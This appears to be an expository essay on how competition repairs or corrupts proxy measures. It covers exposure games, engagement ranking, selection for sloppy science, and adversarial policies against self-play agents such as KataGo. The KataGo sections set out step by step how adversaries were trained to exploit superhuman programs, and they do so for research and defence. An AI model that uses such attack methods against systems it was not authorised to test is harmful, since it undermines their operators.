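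Leaving a move off the list is a much larger mistake, because it amounts to assuming the move is infinitely expensive. Suppose the school has set a threshold of 12, and someone then starts selling the exam answers, which add 6 points to any score, for 0.5. A candidate who buys them can still afford to fake one more point in the old way, so the school now admits everyone with a true score of 5 or more. It could not have foreseen this from its earlier data.

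The introduction to Dalvi and colleagues' paper mentions that spammers break up suspicious words with stray punctuation, but its experiments cover three other kinds of attack: adding words, adding words with a penalty for each character, and replacing words with synonyms. A filter designed for these attacks has no particular defence against a word it has never seen, even one that any human reader would recognise. The researchers expect that such filters will always need regular human intervention, partly to add new features, because adversaries are "resourceful and unpredictable".

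Measuring costs by experiment helps only with the methods that participants try. One of the behaviours in Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's 2026 online appendix is the share of time that a person spends within half a kilometre of the Busara office. Its estimated cost is about 184 billion cents, so in their model, raising that share by one percentage point would take a reward of roughly $1.8 billion per point. Participants evidently didn't respond to the incentive, and the estimation method pushes costs upward when evidence of a response is weak. But the app tracks the phone, so a person could raise the share by leaving it with somebody who works nearby.

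A gaming-resistant rule may even make this kind of surprise worse, because it gives more weight to the features that look hardest to fake. If an opponent finds an easy way to fake one of them, the rule relies on that feature more than an ordinary rule would.

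## Models of many rivals: when competition repairs a measure and when it corrupts it

In the school examples, one candidate's faked points don't take a place from another. When candidates compete for the same prize, each has a reason to care what the others are faking.

The corrective hypothesis, that rivalry repairs bad measures, has three versions, each with its own premise. Rivals lose when another agent games the measure, so they have a reason to find and report gaming, provided someone acts correctly on the reports. Customers can leave a seller whose score no longer reflects its quality, provided they can tell and have a better seller to go to. The errors of different agents may cancel out when a customer compares the agents, provided the errors aren't all in the same direction.

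The corrosive hypothesis rests on three premises:

1. Gaming raises the proxy more cheaply than serving the goal does.
2. The prize goes to whoever scores highest on the proxy.
3. Losers drop out or copy the winners.

Honest agents must therefore game the proxy or disappear, and the survivors give up whatever it leaves out, because working on that does not help them win the prize.

### A game of exposure

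Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 10. Gaming costs 1 and always beats honesty, and equal rivals split the prize. One rival's payoffs are:

| | Other rival is honest | Other rival games |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 5 | 0 |
| Game | 9 | 4 |

Each rival gets 4 more by gaming, whatever the other does, so both game and get 4 each, although both would get 5 if neither did. As with the two players who both exaggerate their height, neither gains an advantage over the other, and together they mislead whoever relies on the scores.

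Now suppose that each rival that games is exposed with probability p, independently of the other. If only one rival is exposed, the other wins the prize. If both game and either both or neither are exposed, they split the prize. An unexposed gamer still beats an honest rival.

Against an honest rival, a gamer expects 10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 − 10p, while an honest agent expects 5. Against a gaming rival, an honest agent expects 10p, because it wins only when the rival is exposed. A gamer expects 4, since two gamers are equally likely to win. Honesty is therefore better against an honest rival if 9 − 10p < 5, and against a gaming rival if 10p > 4. Both conditions give p > 0.4.

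For a prize V and a gaming cost c, the threshold is 1/2 − c/V. Penalties lower it considerably. If an exposed rival must also pay a fine of 10, honesty becomes the better choice at p > 0.2.

Adding rivals makes honesty harder to sustain. When all n rivals are honest, each gets only V/n, so each has less to lose by gaming. Universal honesty is stable only if p exceeds 1 − 1/n − c/V, which is 0.8 for ten rivals in the example.

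More rivals also means more agents who might notice gaming. If each of the others independently has a 20 per cent chance of catching a gamer, the chance that at least one does is 20 per cent with two rivals, which is too low, and about 87 per cent with ten, which is enough. But this assumes that they all keep looking. With two rivals, an honest agent that exposes a gamer gains the whole prize of 10. With ten, the nine honest agents share the prize, so the one that checked gains only about 1.1. A check that costs 2 is therefore worth making with two rivals but not with ten, where each agent would rather leave it to someone else.

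### Who judges the exposure?

The probability p depends on a judge, such as a regulator, a referee or a customer, who has to look at the evidence and decide whether gaming took place. The goal is a true verdict, but the prize depends on the verdict the judge gives. Rivals can therefore game the verdict, which is only a proxy for the truth.

Suppose the judge catches gamers 60 per cent of the time, well above the threshold. Then somebody works out how to hide the evidence, at a cost of 1, so that the judge catches only 20 per cent. Against an honest rival, a gamer who conceals expects 8 − 2 = 6, more than the 5 from honesty. If both rivals game and conceal, each expects 3, and switching to honesty would bring only 2. Both rivals therefore game again, and together they waste 4, compared with 2 without a judge.

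False accusations are another way to game a judge. If making one subtracts 1 from the accuser's payoff and persuades the judge half the time, an agent that accuses an honest rival has an expected payoff of 6.5 instead of 5.

The problem goes away only where checking a claim is easier and more reliable than faking the evidence for it. A customer who can weigh a sack of flour doesn't need to decide which of two millers sounds more honest. Proposals for debate between AI systems rely on a similar hope, that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

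### Customers who can leave

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study the exit version of the repair argument. In their model, creators compete for a platform's recommendation, which is worth 1 to them. Each chooses an amount of quality, q, and an amount of gaming, g, such as sensational wording. In the simplest version:

Engagement = q + g

Creator's cost = q + γg

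User's benefit = q − g/t + α

Here γ is the effort that gaming takes relative to quality (less than 1, so gaming takes less), t is the user's tolerance for gaming, and α is the benefit a user gets from content made with no effort. The platform recommends the most engaging item that the user will accept, and users leave if their benefit falls below zero.

With t = 1 and α = 1, an item with no quality can contain one unit of gaming before the user leaves. Each further unit of gaming requires another unit of quality to keep the user, so the most heavily gamed items are also the best. Immorlica and colleagues prove that gaming and quality rise together in this way whenever users have the same tolerance and gaming costs something.

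They also looked for the pattern in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, using the author's anger as the measure of gaming and the number of favourites as the measure of quality. The two were weakly and positively correlated, at 0.13 in feeds that Twitter ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological ones. This is poor evidence for the theory, because favourites are a form of engagement, and the same correlations would appear if angry tweets attracted more of them.

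The model's equations show how little the right to leave may protect users. With two creators, t = 1 and α = 1, the item that a user sees has these average values:

| Platform recommends by | Quality | Gaming | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, gaming free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Engagement, gaming costs 0.5 a unit | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |

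When gaming takes no effort, creators produce as much quality as they would if the platform rewarded quality directly, but that quality only makes up for the gaming, and users end up no better off than if they had left. Users do better with random recommendations, even though these give creators no reason to make any effort. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random recommendations serve users better than engagement-based ones in general when users have the same tolerance and α is positive. In a related version of the model with two types of user, engagement-based recommendations can do better or worse than random ones.

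The first two rows also illustrate the paper's most surprising theorem, that people consume lower-quality content as gaming takes more effort. Creators who must put more effort into gaming have less left for quality. The paper suggests that platforms could therefore raise quality by publishing their metrics, which makes gaming easier. That advice is doubtful if the goal is to benefit users, because in this example they benefit slightly more when gaming takes some effort.

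Because users can leave, creators can't make them worse off than they would be if they left. To do better than that, users need a better alternative, such as a competing platform with a better metric. The model has many creators but only one platform, so we can't use it to predict whether competition among platforms would produce such an alternative.

### Selection for poor research methods

Corruption can spread even when no one chooses to game the measure. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat or respond to incentives. Each has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which represents the rigour of its methods. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and a new one copies the methods of a successful laboratory with small random changes. Success depends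 on publications, and only positive results on new hypotheses get published.

The table uses the simulation's equations to compare a careful laboratory with a careless one, assuming that one hypothesis in ten is true and that both detect 80 per cent of true effects.

| | Careful (e = 75) | Careless (e = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started per 100 steps | 62.5 | 76.5 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% |
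| Findings published per 100 steps | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Share of those findings that are false | 36% | 69% |

The careless laboratory publishes about two and a half times as much, so more new laboratories copy it. Effort gradually falls to its minimum, at which point the same equations imply that about 88 per cent of published findings are false. Smaldino and McElreath held the detection rate fixed in this version because institutions can measure it at least partly. The laboratories instead save effort by allowing more false positives, which are much harder for reviewers to see.

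The simulation also tested the effect of exposure by letting laboratories repeat one another's studies. When a replication failed, the original laboratory lost 100 times what it had gained from the finding. Effort still fell to its minimum even when half of all studies were replications, though it fell more slowly.

This seems to contradict the exposure game, where a 40 per cent chance of losing the prize was enough. The results differ because the game compares average payoffs, while selection in the simulation favours the highest scorers. For example, 100 careful laboratories might each score 10, while 100 careless ones each score 25 unless a failed replication wipes out their score. If 90 of the careless ones are caught, their average falls to 2.5. But the ten that escaped still hold the top ten places, and the next generation learns from them.

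Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description. The main conclusion held, but they found a coding error in the experiment that let laboratories evolve how often they replicate. In the corrected version, replication rose to nearly 100 per cent of studies and then fell again. Replication was supposed to protect the measure, but the simulation treated every replication as publishable, so careless replications became an easy way to get publications and were part of the reason effort fell.

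Higginson and Munafò's model of science points the same way. According to *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility*, research groups in the model do best for themselves by chasing novel results with small studies that have only a 10 to 40 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Smaldino and McElreath found a similar weakness in real research. Across 44 reviews of published work in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011, the average study had a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, with no improvement over time. The lack of improvement fits their account, but widespread misunderstanding of statistics could also produce it, and they think the explanation is probably a mixture.

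Their simulation is deliberately bleak, because success in it depends only on publication counts. Later studies used related models to explore remedies. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) reproduced the decline and then added random audits by a body outside the contest, which they consider a potentially affordable way to improve quality. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) argue that open science and modified funding lotteries can slow the decline. Such lotteries reduce the advantage of a high score.

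### How much competition is best?

A fair test of the repair argument needs a model in which competition can do some good. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) includes some of the benefits of competition. Agents in the model decide how hard to work. Competition makes many of them work harder and keeps the more talented ones in the system, but it also selects for practices that serve the proxy.

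He represents a practice as a direction between two axes, one for the proxy and one for the goal. In his main case the axes are 45 degrees apart. With an effort of 10, an agent that aims only at the goal produces 10 units of goal value and a proxy score of 7.1, while an agent that aims only at the proxy produces 7.1 units of goal value and a score of 10. The second agent wins, and an imitator of it may replace the first.

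In simulations with 100 agents, performance on both the proxy and the goal was best at an intermediate level of competition, with about 60 per cent of agents at risk of replacement. Agents had little reason to work when competition was very weak. When it was very intense, those with goal-oriented practices gave up, including some talented agents who were contributing more to the goal than the winners were.

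The 60 per cent figure comes from the state of the system after 100 rounds, with agents who cared only about winning and a proxy that was still fairly good, and it isn't a general law. When the proxy is at 45 degrees to the goal, an agent that works only on the proxy loses just 29 per cent of the goal value per unit of effort, and it can make up the loss by working 41 per cent harder. If the two were at right angles, no amount of extra effort on the proxy would help. Braganza finds that the best level of competition is lower when the proxy is worse. An intrinsic desire to serve the goal can stop the long-run drift towards the proxy before it is complete, and the best level of competition is then lower too.

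One of his assumptions makes corruption more likely in the long run. New agents inherit practices but not talent, so selection for proxy-oriented habits accumulates across generations, while selection for talent starts again with each one. The assumption is reasonable for a profession that trains its own successors, but less so where good methods are as easy to copy as bad ones.

Braganza also identifies a gap in the usual economic case for repair. Economists often assume that a firm with a badly designed bonus scheme will lose to firms with better ones, so market competition corrects the measures that firms use internally. This requires profit, the market's own measure, to be a good one. If profit is a poor proxy for what society wants, it is hard to name a higher level of competition that would correct it.

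### Rivals whose biases cancel

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed recent model in support of the view that competition can repair a measure. A user consults several AI systems whose providers each want to influence what the user does. No provider shares the user's goal exactly, but the key assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to it.

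Their main example is a doctor who consults AI advisers built by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each one's goal is the patient's benefit, plus s if the doctor prescribes its own drug or minus s if the doctor prescribes the other's. The s terms cancel, so the average of the two goals is exactly the patient's benefit.

Suppose that both advisers mislead the doctor and the patient's average benefit is 6, when honest advice would produce 10. If either company switched to fully honest advice, the doctor would follow it and the patient would gain 4. The switch would also change the bonuses, by some amount x for one company and −x for the other. One company would gain 4 + x overall and the other 4 − x. At least one of these amounts is positive, so at least one company does better by switching, and the misleading advice is not an equilibrium.

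Collina and colleagues consider a user who tests all the systems and then signs up with the best one. They prove that if the weighted average is never further than ε from the user's goal, the user's expected result in every equilibrium is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide. Under further assumptions, they prove similar results for users who consult all the systems.

The example works because both companies care about the patient as well as about sales. If each cared only about selling its own drug, every prescription would be a gain for one and an equal loss for the other, and the average of their goals would be a constant that didn't depend on the patient. The rivals in the exposure game are like this. So the theorem applies to biased helpers, but it doesn't show that rivals who care only about winning the prize will serve a customer.

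It also requires the user to identify the best adviser. A user who chose the most pleasant or confident adviser would be relying on a proxy, and a company that switched to honest advice might lose the customer.

The averaging assumption could hold if providers' errors are independent and average out to zero, because the simple average of many providers then approaches the user's goal. With ten possible actions, ten possible states of the world and a tolerance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the paper's formula guarantees success with 95 per cent probability only if there are at least 415 providers. Fewer may be enough in practice, but real providers train on similar data and copy one another's methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

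Collina and colleagues tested the assumption with 100 variations of a prompt that asked a language model to rate films. Measured against average human ratings, the best weighted combination had about 71 per cent less squared error than the best single variation. The simple average did worse than the best single variation, so merely pooling opinions can't be relied on to cancel errors. The researchers had to fit the weights to the human ratings, which a user who needs advice wouldn't have, but the theorem requires only that suitable weights exist, not that anyone knows them.

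They also simulated the contest with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and in most cases adding a second provider greatly improved the user's outcome. The simulated games were small and artificial, with three to nine possible actions, and a computer could find their equilibria exactly.

### Collusion and the conditions for repair

Every version of the repair argument fails if the rivals stop opposing one another. In the exposure game, they have no reason to collude in gaming the measure, because honesty costs nothing and both earn more when both are honest. Suppose instead that serving the goal costs 3, and that a rival can game the measure instead for 1. Two honest rivals then keep 2 each. If both game the measure and neither reports the other, they keep 4 each, and the customer gets nothing of value.

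A rival that breaks this pact by exposing the other makes 9 once, which is 5 more than it would have made by staying quiet. If the two then return to honest competition, it makes 2 less in every later contest than it would have under the pact. After three such contests it has lost more than it gained, so the pact can survive as long as neither side expects the contests to end soon.

Rivals may not need to discuss keeping quiet about each other's manipulation, since each knows that an accusation would invite one in return. The American gas traders who filed false price reports alongside their competitors may have been in this position. The theorem on AI advisers does not rule out such silence, because it describes a single round of competition and considers only what one provider would gain by changing its own behavior alone.

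The models broadly agree on four conditions under which competition is likely to repair a measure:

- Verification is cheap, and faking the evidence is hard.
- The rivals' interests are opposed, so that one gains by exposing or outdoing another.
- They can't collude, openly or tacitly.
- The prize depends closely enough on the goal that winning usually requires serving it.

No single model tests all four conditions, and the models agree partly because of what they assume. Modellers who assume a competent judge tend to find that competition repairs the measure, while those who reward output alone tend to find that competition corrupts it. The last condition is also a matter of degree, since a victim that could tie the prize directly to the goal wouldn't need a proxy.

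Easy verification is probably the most valuable of the four. It lets a customer or an outside auditor check claims without the rivals' help, so rivals can no longer protect themselves by agreeing to stay silent. It also makes it easier to tie the prize to the goal. But when only the top few competitors succeed, checks have to catch nearly everyone who games the measure, and even a good judge may not be enough.

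## Experiments with game-playing agents

Two-player games such as Go meet all of the models' conditions for repair. Anyone can check who won, only winning is rewarded, and one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two have no reason to collude. Programs can also play one another millions of times. Rivalry should therefore be at least as likely to remove an agent's weaknesses in these games as in any other setting.

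### Why self-play ought to work

Many strong game programs learn by *self-play*, in which a program plays against copies of itself and adjusts its strategy based on which moves led to wins. If a copy can exploit a weakness, the program loses games, so training should remove that weakness.

Theory supports this hope for two-player zero-sum games. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In these games, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy averages at least a fixed result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) cites proofs that idealized forms of self-play converge to such an equilibrium.

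*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it in a way that amounts to:

exploitability(σ) = max over opposing strategies τ of u(τ, σ) − v

Here u(τ, σ) is what an opponent wins on average by playing τ against σ, and v is what the opponent would win if both sides played optimally. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0.

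In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can choose paper every time. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Choosing each option a third of the time reduces exploitability to 0.

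The same game shows how self-play can fail. Suppose the first version of a program always plays rock, and each new version learns the best response to the one before it. Version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors, and version 4 plays rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor in every round, yet every version has an exploitability of 1. A player who picked one of the first three versions at random each round would be unexploitable.

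Programs that improve in small steps can behave similarly. Savcı (2026) explains in *GARIP* that simple self-play, in which each player keeps shifting toward whatever currently pays better, circles the equilibrium without reaching it. The average of all the versions converges, but developers of large programs normally keep the latest network rather than an average.

Nobody can calculate exploitability for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. Researchers instead train an attacker against a Go program, and the attacker's winnings put a lower bound on the program's exploitability. A failed attack proves much less, because the attacker may have been weak.

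### Beating copies and beating anyone

Self-play training aims to produce a program that can beat anyone, or at least one that nobody can reliably beat. The proxy is the program's results against copies of itself. For a long time, a program that improves by this measure also improves against other opponents, and self-play has produced programs far stronger than any human. But the copies share the program's habits and mistakes. If none of them ever creates a certain kind of position, no version loses games by misjudging it, and training doesn't correct the error. A program and its copies lack the differences in bias that could make the drug companies' advice useful to a doctor.

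An opponent whose habits differ from an agent's can look for positions where the agent makes mistakes and steer the game into them. This makes the agent's failure an adversarial Goodhart effect. An *adversarial policy* is a strategy that researchers train to beat one particular agent in this way.

A sceptic could argue that this is ordinary fragility and has nothing to do with Goodhart's law. Learned programs often fail on inputs unlike their training data, so a Go program that blunders in a bizarre position may just have met something unfamiliar. If so, almost any bizarre behaviour should beat the program, and an opponent would gain little by optimizing against it.

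### Robots that lose to a fallen opponent

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that another team had trained by self-play. The robots played a penalty shootout, two versions of sumo wrestling, and You Shall Not Pass, in which a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, which gave them more variety than training against only the latest version.

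The researchers froze each victim so that it no longer learned. This made the victim part of the adversary's environment, and beating it became an ordinary learning problem. The adversary had no access to the victim's internal workings and received a reward only at the end of a game. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the victim.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86 per cent of its games as the blocker, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without the two touching.

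To find out why, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing its view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. They also retrained the runner against a mixture of the adversary and the normal blocker.

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |
| Retrained | 57% | about 10% |

When the runner could not see the blocker, it did worse against a normal opponent but was nearly immune to the adversary. The adversary must therefore have been winning by influencing what the runner saw, not by getting in its way.

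The researchers also tested the sceptic's explanation by giving the victims two unfamiliar opponents, one that moved at random and one that lay limp. These opponents won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so strangeness alone was not enough to beat the victims in those games. In the penalty shootout, however, they won as many as 30 to 50 per cent of games, and the sceptic's explanation may account for a good part of that result.

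The attack did not always work. In sumo, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the adversary could not lie down and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent, less often than normal opponents did. The adversary did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged "ant" bodies. The researchers attribute this to the ant having fewer joint positions with which to influence what its opponent sees.

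Retraining protected the runner from the adversary it had trained against, but the runner then lost more often to the normal blocker. A runner retrained against the adversary alone could no longer deal with a normal blocker. When the researchers trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, these won at least as often as the first had, but by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that the defence had worked against attacks based on confusion. The result modestly supports the idea that rivalry can correct a bad measure, since tripping a runner is closer to blocking it than confusing it is.

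### How to beat a superhuman Go program

The robots may have been exploitable only because they played worse than people would. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Go players take turns placing stones on a board to enclose territory, and they capture enemy stones by surrounding them.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses both to explore possible continuations. Each *visit* is one step of this exploration, and more visits generally mean stronger play. The estimated chance of winning is itself a proxy, which KataGo learned from games between copies of itself and optimizes when it chooses a move.

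The attack worked as follows:

1. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, but had no direct access to the numbers inside it. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access.
2. The adversary started from a random network and played against a frozen KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
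3. A beginner would lose nearly every game to the finished program, so the adversary first faced early versions from KataGo's training. Once it won often enough, it moved on to later versions and then to victims that searched more.
4. In ordinary self-play, a program searches on the assumption that its opponent would choose moves as it does. The adversary's search instead consulted KataGo's network whenever it was KataGo's turn.

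The first result was a "pass attack", which won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player in that setting. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary secures a corner of the board and leaves stray stones in the area that KataGo controls. KataGo could still capture these stones, but it passes. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. Under the scoring rule in use, an area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones, so KataGo scores nothing for most of its territory and loses.

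KataGo lost these games under rules on which it had trained, though the result looks like a technicality by the standards of human play. People usually agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting, and by that standard KataGo was winning easily. But KataGo had trained under randomly varied rules, which its network receives as part of its input, and the rules in these games were at least as common in training as any other combination. KataGo's developer put their share at a few per cent of the training data, growing to perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. The researchers had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass more like a human.

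The positions were probably unfamiliar to KataGo, as the sceptic says, but that is part of the Goodhart explanation. Training against copies of itself determined which positions KataGo learned to handle, and the adversary found positions that this training had not prepared it for.

This flaw was easy to repair. Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the pass attack then lost all 1,000 test games. The patched program was about as strong as before. So far, the episode fits the corrective hypothesis well.

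The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched program, and it learned the "cyclic attack". The adversary gets KataGo to form a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Without search, the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, the unpatched version lost 97.3 per cent of games and the patched one 95.7 per cent. With 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the unpatched version still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training this adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

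In these games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until late in the game, and often until one move before it lost the ring. The estimate stayed close to its maximum as KataGo's real prospects disappeared, much as the victim's score in the earlier noise example rose while the value of its choices fell.

KataGo's developer gives a plausible reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the later research on defences. Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the network gets too little data to learn them, and what it learns from ordinary fights between groups does not carry over well enough.

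### A loop in the rankings

Both adversaries play Go so badly that amateurs beat them. Yet they beat KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. These results form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. Game theorists call such relationships *non-transitive*, because no ranking from best to worst can predict who beats whom.

Self-play works best when a game is transitive. If beating a player always meant being stronger overall, a program that kept beating its former selves would have to improve. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that real games such as Go become more transitive as players become more skilled, but they found a large non-transitive loop at a level of skill that no human has reached.

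Two other superhuman programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the research team learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot the enormous advantage of nine extra stones at the start.

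People had been playing against KataGo and using it to analyse games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. One opponent trained only to beat KataGo did more to expose them than years of ordinary competition, including games against professionals.

### Does more rivalry repair the damage?

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08 per cent of its self-play games to start from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. Within months, the original adversary won almost no games against the new networks. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

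The original cyclic adversary's win rate fell to 0 per cent against the network trained on hand-made positions. Further training of the adversary brought its win rate back up to 92 per cent with only a slight variation on the old strategy. This training used 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence.

A separate adversary found a "gift attack" that involves no rings. It relies on Go's superko rule, which forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then needs to capture one back, which the rule forbids. KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives a list of the moves they forbid, so, as with the pass attack, an unfamiliar rule can't explain the failure.

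The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained the victim against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. About 18 per cent of the victim's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play. This is the most direct test here of whether continued rivalry makes an agent harder to exploit.

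The third defence changed the network's architecture. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it built up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Some people suspected that this made it bad at recognising large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits, the program plays at the level of top humans.

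The table shows some of the results, together with Wang and colleagues' result for the undefended network.

| Defence | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
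| Nine-round arms race | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | New cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences held against an opponent that could train against it. The new adversary that beat the nine-round victim 81 per cent of the time had never met any of the intermediate victims, and it needed less than 5 per cent of the final victim's computing power. (512 visits is well above the 64 at which the researchers consider KataGo superhuman.)

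The defences helped somewhat. The undefended network lost 82 per cent of games even with a million visits, while the defended networks did better with far fewer. *Adversarial policies in Go*, on the project's website, reports that the adversary that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits won only 27 per cent at 65,536. The new adversary almost stopped beating the nine-round victim when the victim searched more deeply, and training the adversary further didn't help.

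*Beyond the Board* reports that attackers needed more computing power against the defended KataGo than against the undefended one, but this isn't true at every level of search. The new adversary was winning more than 60 per cent of games against the nine-round victim at 256 visits sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended network.

Unlike Dalvi's spam filter and simulated spammer, which cycled because each side undid its earlier changes, the Go victims accumulated gains during the arms race. With at least 16 visits, they typically beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But these gains didn't generalise. Every adversary in the series attacked a ring, but the rings varied in size, position and the stones they enclosed. People find all these variants about equally easy to handle, whereas the victims seemed to need separate training for each.

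Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, because defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. If they are right, the main obstacle is a shortage of varied opponents to train against.

The vision transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. The original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer without further training. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network mixing transformer layers with a conventional design reduced the cyclic adversary's success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent in tests based on 24 games with ring patterns. This suggests that architecture matters somewhat, but those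 games came from attacks on a different network, so the result doesn't show how the mixed network would fare against an adversary trained to beat it.

### Training against a varied population

If copies are too similar, one remedy is to train against a more varied group. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) keeps a pool of strategies, finds the best mixture of them, trains a new strategy to beat that mixture, and adds the new strategy to the pool.

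In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the pool starts with rock. The best response is paper, so paper joins. The best mixture of rock and paper is to play paper every time, and the best response to that is scissors, so scissors joins. With all three in the pool, the best mixture is a third of each, which no strategy can beat, so the process stops. Simple self-play cycled forever because each version had to beat only the one before it. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used a related "league", in which some agents trained specifically to exploit others.

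Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues call these methods promising, but neither group tested them on Go. They may help less there than in rock-paper-scissors, where finding the best response is trivial. A pool can protect a Go program from the cyclic attack only after some member has discovered the attack, and discovery took the most computation in the nine-round experiment. Gleave's robots had trained against many old versions of their opponents and were still easy to exploit, so a pool made up of versions of a single opponent may not be varied enough.

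Another approach pulls each new version of a program toward earlier versions, which dampens the circling. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, does this with a periodic snapshot of itself. Savcı compared snapshots with a running average of past versions. At matched settings, training collapsed into an exploitable strategy in 10 of 40 runs with snapshots and in none with the running average. Across all the settings he tried, the difference was not statistically significant. Both methods were far more robust than training with a fixed reference or no reference. These experiments used small games, and the benefit appeared only where simple self-play went in circles.

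A recent result from a game simpler than Go is more favorable to self-play. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers froze Solly at different stages of training and trained new agents to exploit each version. In a small three-player game, the exploiters earned an average of about 1.0 per round against the version with 10,000 training steps, and they found later versions increasingly hard to exploit.

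This result favours the corrective hypothesis, but an opponent trained to attack the agent might still beat it. KataGo also looked very hard to beat until it faced such an opponent. Exact calculations avoid this problem in games small enough to allow them. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses them because tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' flaws.

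Rock-paper-scissors shows how this happens. Against players who choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, someone who always plays paper wins 0.25 per round on average, while someone who mixes all three equally averages zero. A tournament full of these rock-heavy players would rank the paper player first, even though its exploitability is 1 and the mixer's is 0. Competition in a weak field can therefore select for strategies that are easier to exploit.

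*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* builds on the restricted Nash response, a compromise in which the player prepares for an opponent that follows a predicted strategy with probability p and plays freely the rest of the time. A higher p increases the player's winnings if the prediction is right, but also its potential losses if the prediction is wrong.

### KataGo's defences in 2026

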